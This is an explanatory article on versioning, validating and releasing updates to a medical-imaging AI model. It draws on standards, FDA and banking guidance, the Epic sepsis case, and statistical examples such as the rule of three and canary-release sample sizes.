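Some of the difficulty comes from deliberate randomness, because training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. Engineers can control this by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that the generator produces the same sequence each time.

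Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same with the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it rounds the total of 1,008 up to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Training magnifies the difference because each step builds on the weights from the step before. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model.

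Careful engineering can make training exactly repeatable, but the results generally do not carry over to a different type of processor or a different release of the training software, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The paper cites a team led by Chen that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the sources of variation. It also cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which calls the irreproducibility of machine learning a "myth" that careful engineering can dispel. The X-ray company might need to remake a model three years later, when it has probably replaced both its processors and its training software. Many teams don't attempt exact reproduction even over a short period. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* describes training with fixed versions of 129 software packages on one type of processor,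 but does not claim that a second run would give identical weights.

A company should keep the weights of every release, because retraining from the same recipe produces a new version that needs its own testing. The same applies to retraining to correct a fault in the data. Some of the differences between the old and new models will come from the correction and some from chance, and the company can separate them only by training several times with different seeds.

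### Bills of materials for models and datasets

The records described so far are mostly internal. A company can pass them to customers and regulators in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated their baseline for these lists. The updated baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), adds a hash for each component and a signature by whoever wrote the list. It also applies to AI software, although CISA accepts that AI may need further entries.

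The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries had recommended such entries in May (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The entries, none of which are mandatory, cover a model's version, hash and lineage, and each dataset's identifier, hash and origin, including how people labelled it. If whoever writes the list cannot get a model's version or hash, as with many hosted models, the entry should be "unknown".

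None of the 13 entries for a model in the G7 list is specifically for the datasets that trained it, which matters for tracing faults. A supplier can probably record the link under a more general entry for dependencies, but it could also fill in the whole list without telling the customer which dataset went into which model.

Two competing formats can hold this information. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines the current version, 1.7. CycloneDX can record a dataset either as a description inside the model's entry or as a component with its own identifier. The OWASP CycloneDX project suggests the description for private data, such as health records. For the X-ray company's internal records, the separate component is better because the entry for every model that used the dataset can refer to the same identifier.

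The other format, SPDX, began as a way to track software licences. Its stable version, 3.0.1, has profiles for AI and for datasets. The first two conditions for conforming to the dataset profile concern licences (SPDX, *Dataset*). In January 2026, SPDX published a release candidate of version 3.1 for testing (SPDX, 2026). According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), it updates both profiles and adds new ones, including one for safety.

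### What EN 18286 asks for

Clause 9.1.1 of EN 18286 turns some of this into requirements. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC say that the provider **shall** have procedures to ensure that the version of each AI system:

- is clearly identifiable, so that the provider can link the product in use to its instructions and technical documentation;
- links to all the written evidence and documentation that the standard requires;
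- is traceable to all "economic operators" to whom the provider has supplied it.

The draft adds that the system version **should** link to the technical versions of its components, such as specific models, and to other relevant information, "including datasets". A note mentions a software bill of materials as one way to provide the evidence.

The division between "shall" and "should" is awkward. The clause requires a provider to know where it sent each version, but only recommends linking each version to its datasets. The technical documentation may well describe the training data in general terms, but a provider could meet every "shall" without recording, for example, that release 5 used the second version of a particular label set.

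The term "economic operators" may also not cover a hospital that buys through a distributor, because in EU product law it usually refers to businesses in the supply chain, such as importers and distributors. And the company's record of what it supplied can differ from what a hospital runs, as in the earlier example of a hospital stuck on an old version. The final standard's wording may differ from the draft on these points.

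### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

Delivery records show which hospital received a model version, but identifying the version that scored a particular patient's scan requires a log that the system writes as it runs. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard meant to help providers do this.

CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, describes a log entry as typically containing a time, the source of the entry, the type of event and the data itself. Three things can trigger an entry: ordinary operation (such as a user's request), automated monitoring (such as a warning about unusual inputs) and human intervention. The provider selects which events to log according to risk and must justify the selection in its technical documentation; the draft does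 not prescribe one list for every system. Logging functions "shall" make it possible to connect related entries only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

The model version would be the most useful item in each log entry for a recall. The summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists error details, times and component identifiers among the information to log. A component identifier might be just "triage model", so the X-ray company should add the release number and the hash. It also has to decide how long to keep the logs. VDE notes that the draft does not expect companies to keep them all indefinitely, but a company that deletes its logs after a year cannot identify the patients affected by a fault it finds after two years.

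The standard reached the last draft stage in June 2026 but was not yet final. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that it supplies the technical content, while EN 18229-1, a European standard still in preparation, is meant to link that content to the AI Act and give the presumption of conformity.

### A recall at the X-ray company

Suppose a radiologist at the X-ray company reviews a sample of training labels and finds that scans showing a small collapsed lung have the label "routine". The engineers trace this to a conversion script that ran when the company made version 2 of dataset B. Version 1 is correct. The company has four releases in use:

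| Release | How the company made it | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Trained on dataset A and version 1 of dataset B | 30 |
| 5 | Trained on dataset A and version 2 of dataset B | 90 |
| 5-small | Compressed copy of release 5 | 20 |
| 6 | Release 5 with further training on dataset C | 60 |

An engineer who searches the training records for version 2 of dataset B finds only release 5, which is used at 90 hospitals. The search misses the compressed copy, which was made without training, and release 6, whose last round of training used a different dataset. The engineer has to check the records of each model's ancestors to find that both descend from release 5. Without those records, the company would have missed 80 of the 170 hospitals.

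The company then has the software at all 200 sites report the hash of the weights it has loaded. One of the 30 hospitals listed under release 4 is actually running release 5, because it took part in a trial and nobody switched it back. The recall now covers 171 hospitals.

The company tells them to read scans in order of arrival, instead of the model's order, until they can return to release 4. If each of the 171 hospitals has used an affected release for 60 days, the logs should list about 140,000 scans. Radiologists have read or will read all of them, so the urgent task is to find collapsed lungs among the scans still waiting. The logs also cover hospitals that used an affected release earlier but have since switched, which a list of current installations would leave out.

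The company can tell from the records which models the bad labels could have affected, but not whether they did any damage. A few hundred wrong labels among hundreds of thousands might make no measurable difference, and the further training behind release 6 might have corrected the error. To find out, the company would need to test the models on scans of collapsed lungs. Until it has the results, it has good reason to treat all three releases as faulty.

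### Finding the fault in the first place

With good records, the company can find within hours which hospitals a known fault affects, and withdraw three releases without disturbing the 29 hospitals that actually run release 4. This improves safety, because patients with collapsed lungs may be waiting in the meantime.

The records can also help when a hospital is the first to notice a problem. If missed collapsed lungs were concentrated at sites running releases 5, 5-small and 6, the releases' common ancestor would be an obvious place to look. But someone has to collect the reports of missed cases and compare them with the version records, and companies may not have linked the two. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that existing tools rarely connect signals from live models with lineage records and the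 people responsible. Few of the studies had tested their tools in realistic production settings.

No one could have found the wrong labels from the records alone. Version 2 of dataset B had a correct hash, release 5 had a valid signature, and the bill of materials could have been complete. If the radiologist had sampled a different batch, the company would have kept supplying release 5.

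## Validating a model before release

Version records show where a model came from, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it is good enough. People call several different activities "validation", so a company that has done one can easily believe, or tell its customers, that it has done another.

### Five meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, a validation set is a portion of the data that developers hold back from training and use to compare candidate models. The X-ray company might train 20 candidates with different settings and keep the one that misses the fewest urgent scans in this set. The winner's score overstates how well it works, because luck helped it win. Suppose all 20 candidates have a true miss rate of 2% on urgent scans, and the company tries each on a different batch of 149 urgent scans. Each candidate has a 5% chance of missing none, but there is a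 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will miss none. Developers therefore hold back another portion, the test set, and use it only after choosing a model.

Medical researchers use "validation" in almost the opposite sense. Their term "external validation" means testing a finished model on patients from somewhere else. "We validated the model on 5,000 scans" can therefore describe fairly weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on who wrote it.

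Data validation checks what goes into the model. Software confirms that each file is a chest X-ray of the expected size and brightness, and rejects the rest. This catches images that a hospital sends with black and white reversed. It would not have caught the wrong labels in dataset B, because "routine" is an acceptable label.

Engineers distinguish validation from verification. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC define verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". If the X-ray system's specification requires it to flag 98% of urgent scans and return each score within ten seconds, confirming with test results that it does both is verification. The draft defines validation as "verification where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose". Under this definition, validation includes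 verification but also requires a judgement about the requirements. If the specification's list of urgent findings left out collapsed lungs, the system could meet every requirement and still be unfit for triage. A note to the definition adds that the concept is "not directly related to validation datasets used in machine learning".

The definition and its example come from the vocabulary of measurement science. A laboratory that has a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water can also validate the same procedure for human serum, but it needs separate evidence for that purpose. Similarly, the X-ray company would have to validate its model again before offering it for children, even if it changed none of the weights. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use that a provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements".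 If a salesperson writes that the product suits children's hospitals, the company has to validate it for that use too.

In banking, validation is a review of a model by people independent enough to criticise it. They look at the developers' reasoning as well as the test results.

Of the meanings of "validation", fitness for purpose matters most to patients. The other activities can provide evidence of it, but a company could do all of them and still have a model that is unsuitable for its intended use.

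### The ML Test Score

Google's *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) was an influential early attempt to grade a team's testing. It lists 28 tests in four groups of seven: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and sharing the written results, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The team's final score is the lowest of the four group totals.

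Suppose the X-ray company earns 6 points for data, 5.5 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring. Its score is the lowest of these, 1, which Breck and colleagues interpret as a warning of possible serious holes in reliability. The average, 4.6, would have put the company in the band for mission-critical systems. Using the minimum stops a team from making up for a neglected area with extra work on one it enjoys.

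The rubric gives credit for running tests, whatever the results. A company that documents a 10% miss rate in elderly patients gets the same credit as one that documents a 1% miss rate. The rubric also sets no minimum number of cases for a test.

Ordinary software has since taken over much of the list. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a system at Google that checked several petabytes of incoming data a day for hundreds of product teams. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) puts more weight on human review. It adapts the scale that space engineers use to rate how mature a technology is, with a review before a model moves up a level. In the same year, ISO and IEC published TS 4213, a technical specification on measuring the performance of classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. None of these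 documents sets the level of performance a medical product must reach.

### How many scans are enough

Suppose the X-ray model flags every urgent scan in a test. Its true miss rate is probably not zero, since a larger test might have included a scan that it misses. If the model misses a proportion *p* of urgent scans, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

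(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the shortcut to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), and statisticians now call it the rule of three.

The table gives the exact number of urgent scans needed for each of four claims. Only 5% of scans are urgent, so the company has to collect about 20 times that many scans, and radiologists have to identify the urgent ones.

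| Claim about the miss rate | Urgent scans needed, with no misses | Scans of all kinds | Time for all 200 hospitals to take them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2% | 149 | About 3,000 | 1 day |
| At most 1% | 299 | About 6,000 | 2 days |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | About 60,000 | 3 weeks |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 600,000 | 7 months |

The 95% confidence level means that a model with a true miss rate at or above the bound would have no misses in the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true miss rate is below the bound.

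A model therefore has to be considerably better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. The X-ray model's true miss rate is 2% of urgent scans, so in a test of 149 it would miss three on average and has only a 5% chance of missing none. To have an 80% chance of passing a test of even the weaker claim "at most 3%", it would need to be tested on roughly 1,600 urgent scans.

A test can include some misses and still support a claim, but it has to be larger. With one miss allowed, the company needs 236 urgent scans to support a miss rate of "at most 2%", and it has to fix that number in advance. If it starts with 149, finds a miss and keeps adding scans until the result supports the claim, it gets several chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

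The company's retraining procedure uses 20,000 test scans, of which about 1,000 are urgent. If the model misses 20 of the urgent scans, its measured miss rate is 2%, but the upper bound on its true miss rate is about 2.9%. Over a year, the model would miss 1,000 urgent scans at the measured rate and 1,450 at the upper bound.

### What the calculation assumes

The bound depends on two assumptions that are often false: that the test scans are independent, and that the company draws them from the same mix of cases the model will be used on.

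Repeated scans of one patient are not independent. A patient with a small collapsed lung may have five X-rays in a week, and if a rib hides the problem in one, it probably hides it in the others. Suppose 150 urgent test scans come from 30 such patients, and the model gets each patient's five scans either all right or all wrong. The test then has only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 2% to almost 10%. Scans from one machine can be related in the same way, because a single odd setting affects them all. The company can reduce the problem by using one scan per patient and many hospitals, or use a statistical method that accounts for clustering.

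A test set drawn from the wrong mix of hospitals can mislead even when every scan is independent. Suppose 80% of urgent scans come from hospitals with modern equipment, where the model misses 0.5%, and 20% come from hospitals with old machines, where it misses 8%. The overall miss rate is 2%. If the company takes all 149 test scans from modern hospitals, the model has a 47% chance of missing none, compared with 5% for a random sample of all urgent scans. A test with no misses would let the company report a miss rate of "at most 2%" to the hospitals with old machines, where the true rate is 8%.

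A properly mixed sample still supports only a claim about average performance. If one urgent scan in 50 shows a collapsed lung, a sample of 149 contains about three. Even if the model catches all three, its miss rate for that condition could be as high as 63%. The company needs a separate, enlarged sample for each condition or type of hospital it wants to make a claim about. Collecting such a sample for each of the 200 hospitals would take seven months, since an average hospital has only 250 urgent scans a year.

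The calculation is also valid only if the labels are correct. If the faulty conversion script had processed the test scans as well as dataset B, the test set would have contained collapsed lungs labelled "routine", and a model that missed them would have been marked correct on those scans.

The validation result applies to the version the company tested, during the months when the scans were taken. It may not hold after an update, and the company has to keep monitoring for changes in the hospitals.

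### The Epic sepsis model

External validation can show how much a model's performance in a hospital differs from the developer's figures. The best-known example, from 2021, tested a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, had developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

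*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, and guessing would achieve 0.5. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.

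Both datasets were too large for chance to explain the gap. Part of it probably comes from different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had relied partly on billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic objected that a hospital is supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a reasonable point about the alert threshold, but changing the threshold does not change the area under the curve.

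A later Michigan study of more than 77,000 hospital stays, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found a more basic problem. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, Epic's model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, when a warning is of little use to them.

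In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, according to the health news site STAT.

The X-ray model could have a similar flaw. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. A model can learn to recognise images from these machines and give them high scores. It would then alert radiologists to patients the ward staff already knew were very ill. A random sample from all 200 hospitals would not expose this shortcut, because it works in all of them, so someone has to check how the model gets its answers.

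### Independent review in banking

Large US banks have had detailed guidance on this kind of questioning since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The guidance followed the financial crisis, in which banks had relied on models that badly underestimated their losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The three agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

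Under SR 26-2, a bank's validators assess a model's **conceptual soundness** by examining its design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. When a model's theory is hard to examine, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using methods that show which inputs drive its output. A reviewer at the X-ray company might notice the portable machines at this stage.

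**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's outputs with what happened. A bank can check how many of the borrowers its model rated as safe later defaulted. The X-ray company can compare its scores with patients' final diagnoses. The bank sets its own thresholds for acceptable error, and if the results fall outside them, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Validation also includes monitoring after release.

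The agencies also expect **effective challenge**, which is critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need the right expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The X-ray company's clinical lead has the expertise and can refuse a release, but isn't independent if their bonus depends on releasing a new version every quarter. An outside radiologist would be independent but might have no power to stop a release.

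SR 11-7 had a slightly different list. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives it as competence, incentive and influence, and argues that a challenge loses its value if any of them is missing. Replacing incentive with independence seems to be a loss, because an independent reviewer with no stake in a launch may have no particular reason to look hard for faults. Orrick also notes that the agencies dropped the old detail on reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. They now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This is true but leaves out that rigour is much harder for a bank to check than an organisation chart.

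Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may need a model too urgently to validate it first. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. During an outbreak of a new lung disease, the X-ray company might supply an unfinished model to five hospitals on this basis, with a radiologist checking the ordinary queue every hour.

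Much of this also applies to models bought from a supplier. A bank may not get the supplier's code or training data, but the agencies still expect it to understand the model's design and check the results itself. Hospitals that bought Epic's model were in a similar position, and few had published a validation of it before the Michigan team did.

SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies write that not complying with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". Supervisors will therefore probably criticize a bank that skips validation and makes large losses, but they may not if it loses nothing.

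### Whether the guidance should cover generative AI

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI stay in scope. If the X-ray company were a bank, the guidance would cover its triage model but not a language model that drafted radiology reports, even though omitting a finding from a report could do at least as much harm as reading a scan late.

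Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion ten days after the guidance came out. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), she said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-moving technologies may need a different approach. In the meantime, she expected banks to rely on their other risk-management practices in ways that encourage innovation.

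There is also a technical case for it. Banks have traditionally validated models at a single point in time, and those models had known inputs and a fixed calculation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an agent built on a language model can take different steps when given the same instructions twice, and that its behaviour also depends on the documents it retrieves and the tools it uses. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that SR 11-7 relied on outputs staying stable between reviews, which frequent retraining undermines. The rule of three has the same difficulty, because a clean result on 149 tasks applies only to the agent, tools and documents tested, and all of these could be different a week later.

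Critics mostly accept that the old methods fit badly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing down careful use of them, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. When agents work in a chain, each acts on the previous one's output, so a mistake can spread through all of them with no one person responsible for the result.

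The gap also affects the public, since consumers are starting to deal with agents that the main US framework for supervising banks' models does not cover (*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, 2026). Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that a group of attorneys general urged Congress in September to go in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance may be impractical at this speed but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

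In the OCC's bulletin announcing the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In November the OCC (2026), acting alone, gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new term for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Higher-consequence uses may also need more independent validation.

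As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, this framework creates no new requirements for banks. It also covers only the banks that the OCC supervises. But it weakens the case for excluding generative and agentic systems completely, because the OCC now suggests that some principles of model risk management may be useful for them, with the frequency and independence of the checks adapted to each use. The agencies could have written something similar in April. Effective challenge does not require a model to have stable outputs, and it is probably more necessary for an agent that can move money than for a credit-scoring model.

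Banks have begun to use AI agents to read model documentation and draft findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) observes that SR 26-2 covers a credit model but not the agent that helps validate it, so the bank has to decide for itself how to check the agent. Comparing the agent's work with manual validation is not a fair test, because the bank usually has to digitise its evidence, sort out conflicting versions and automate its routine tests before the agent can start. Those steps would improve validation without any agent. The agent can also get credit for repeating a discrepancy that an automated test has already found. If the X-ray company wanted an agent to review its releases, it should first set up the automated tests, then credit the agent only with faults that the tests miss.

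## Approving, releasing and withdrawing an update

A validation result applies to one version, and the X-ray company makes a new version every quarter. Fixing a known fault could take months if every update needed full approval, but if no update needed it, hospitals would soon be running models that nobody outside the company had assessed. EU and US regulators have reached similar compromises. A company can get expected changes approved in advance, but an unexpected change with serious effects needs fresh approval.

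### Substantial modification

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements, before it goes on the EU market. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 keeps the Act's definition of that term almost unchanged. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

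The size of the change doesn't matter. The company could replace every weight in the model without making a substantial modification, as long as it had planned the retraining. But if it started offering the unchanged model for children's X-rays without having planned to, it would alter the intended purpose and would probably need a new assessment.

The phrase "affects compliance" is vague. An update that cuts the miss rate from 2% to 1.5% affects accuracy, which is a legal requirement, but it would be odd to make the company wait for permission to release the improvement. A sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when the earlier assessment no longer shows that the system complies. Under this reading, the company has to work out how much of its old evidence still holds for the new version.

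Under the draft, the provider **shall** validate a new version before release, even if the modification is not substantial, against limits for acceptable results that it documents in advance. It **shall** also review the consequences of planned changes and of unintended ones, such as a hospital's new image sharpening. If it finds harm to quality, a risk it had not accepted at the last assessment, or a gap in monitoring, it has to act where necessary.

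### Approval in advance

Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Aviation does not currently allow learning in service. The X-ray model doesn't learn between releases, but the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind, and the draft's clause on predetermined changes, 9.3.4, can also apply to "other situations".

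Under that clause, the documentation can include a description of the changes and their expected effect on performance, a way to identify each version, a step-by-step procedure with test methods and numerical limits, and an assessment of the risks. In a standard, "can" expresses a possibility, so a provider that leaves out any of these does not breach the clause. The Act is stricter because it makes the documentation a condition of the exemption. The final text of EN 18286 may be stricter too.

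The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls its version a predetermined change control plan. The guidance in force is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August 2025. It replaced a version from December 2024, which Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes as letting a manufacturer make changes that the FDA authorised with the original marketing application. The plan has three parts, as outlined by Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For the X-ray company, they might contain the following:

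- **Planned modifications:** the company will retrain the model on new scans from the same 200 hospitals, without changing its design or intended purpose.
- **Modification protocol:** this sets out how the company will collect and label the scans, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the pass marks and what happens if a version fails.
- **Impact assessment:** this covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, a version that catches more collapsed lungs might also raise more false alarms and delay other patients.

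A manufacturer can then make the changes covered by its authorised plan without a new application. The guidance also explains when a change still needs one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, but the exemption comes from a law Congress passed in December 2022. A company that departs from its plan therefore loses the exemption for that change.

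### Three changes that test the rules

Suppose the X-ray company wants to retrain every month instead of every quarter. If the plan covers monthly retraining and specifies the data, tests and pass marks, each new version can be released without a new approval. If it covers only quarterly retraining, the company needs to check whether monthly retraining falls outside the plan. The change might matter because radiologists would have a third of the time to label and check each batch of scans.

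A new type of scanner is harder to handle because the change happens at the hospital. If the instructions list the supported scanners, adding one changes the conditions of use, and therefore arguably the intended purpose. The company can plan for this by stating in advance which kinds of scanner it might add and how well the model must perform on each. If the instructions specify only "digital chest X-ray machines", the new scanner is already within the intended purpose, so the hospital can start using it without a formal change and without telling anyone, even though the model may perform badly on it.

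Many small changes that add up are the hardest case. Suppose the plan lets each monthly version have a miss rate up to 0.1 percentage points higher than the version before, to allow for chance. After 12 updates, the miss rate could rise from 2% to 3.2%, or from 1,000 missed scans a year to 1,600, although every update was within the limit. An assessor could reasonably treat the 12 updates as one change, but the definition of substantial modification refers to "a change", and it is unclear whether that covers a series of updates.

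The company's own procedure is stricter, rejecting any version that misses more urgent test scans than the one before, but it can still let a worse version through. Suppose that, on 1,000 urgent test scans, an update on average catches five that the old version missed and misses six that the old version caught. The update is worse, but it would still pass by chance about 44% of the time. If the engineers retrain and try again after each failure, a slightly worse version will probably pass before long.

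The company should therefore also compare every version with the one the regulator originally assessed, and set a limit on the total decline, such as a maximum miss rate of 2.3%. The EN 18286 draft mentions the "cumulative impact" of predetermined changes, but only among the things a provider can document.

### How much evidence carries over

Suppose the company has good evidence about the old version's failure rate and wants to know what it implies for the new one. If the two versions give different answers on a share *d* of cases, then:

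new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *d*

Whenever the new version fails, either the old version gave the same answer and failed too, or the two versions disagreed. The rate of the first kind of failure cannot exceed the old failure rate, and the rate of the second cannot exceed *d*.

This bound can be very loose when failures concern a small group of cases. Suppose the old and new X-ray models disagree about whether to flag 0.5% of all scans, or 5,000 scans a year. In the worst case, all 5,000 are urgent scans that only the old model flagged. That is 10% of the 50,000 urgent scans each year, so the bound on the miss rate is 2% + 10% = 12%. The new model could therefore miss 6,000 urgent scans a year, six times the old model's 1,000, even though the two models agree on 99.5% of all scans.

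The bound also assumes that both rates come from the same mix of cases. If the company measured the old model's miss rate before half the hospitals bought new scanners, it cannot simply add today's disagreement rate to the old rate.

Relying on engineers' confidence that the new version is an improvement can lead an assessor to overestimate its reliability. In *On Reliability Assessment when a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (2020), Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao examined what an assessor may conclude about new software from an old product's record and a belief that the new software is better. They found that even if the new software is certainly at least as reliable, treating it as though it were the old software can make the assessor too optimistic after a successful test.

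For example, suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the old X-ray model misses practically no collapsed lungs, a 25% chance that it misses 1% of them and a 25% chance that it misses 10%. The update reduces a 10% miss rate to 1% and leaves the lower rates unchanged. The new version therefore has a 50% chance of missing practically none and a 50% chance of missing 1%. The engineers test it on 100 scans of collapsed lungs, and it misses none. If they started from the old model's odds, they would put the chance of a 1% miss rate at 15%, instead of the 27% they would get from the correct odds.

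Testing on 100 scans would almost certainly expose a 10% miss rate but often would not expose a 1% rate. The update therefore made the remaining fault harder to find by reducing the miss rate from 10% to 1%. Even when the company is right that an update is an improvement, it needs to test the new version and be careful about what it assumes beforehand.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version scores copies of live scans, but the hospitals continue to act on the old version's scores. Patients face no risk from the new version, and the company can see where the two disagree.

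In 60 days the hospitals take about 164,000 scans, so at a disagreement rate of 0.5% radiologists need to check only about 820. If they find 25 urgent scans that the old version flagged and the new one did not, those are about 0.3% of the roughly 8,200 urgent scans in that period. The bound on the new version's miss rate then falls from 12% to 2.3%.

Allowing for chance, the 95% upper bound on the share of urgent scans lost is about 0.4%. If the company knows the old miss rate only from its usual test, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 2.9%, and the two bounds add up to 3.3%. Because either bound could be wrong, the company can have at least 90% confidence in the sum, not 95%.

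Shadow running cannot show how people or other software would respond to the new version. The hospital's software might fail to read the new version's scores, or radiologists might start ignoring the priority queue because it has too many false alarms. The limitation is greater for a chatbot, because what a user writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. Developers can compare two versions' replies to the same message but cannot see how the whole conversation would have gone.

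### Canary release

Suppose a canary release sends 10% of scans to the new X-ray model, and the new model's true miss rate is 3% instead of 2%. The company wants a test with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting this rise. A standard approximation for the number of urgent scans that the new version must score is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 9) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,930

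The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The division by 9 is there because nine times as many scans stay on the old version, which makes its miss rate less uncertain. The last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect. A common variant of the formula gives about 1,600.

At 10% of traffic, the new version receives about 14 urgent scans a day, so collecting roughly 1,900 takes 140 days. The table shows how the time depends on the size of the canary.

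| Share of traffic on the new version | Urgent scans it must score | Time needed | Extra urgent scans missed in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 3.6 years | 18 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 140 days | 19 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 44 days | 30 |

The canary limits harm, since releasing the new version to everyone for the same 140 days would have led to about 190 extra missed urgent scans instead of 19. But the company retrains every quarter, so the next version would arrive before the test had finished. A one-month canary would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the rise, so if it found no problem, it could easily have been too short to find one.

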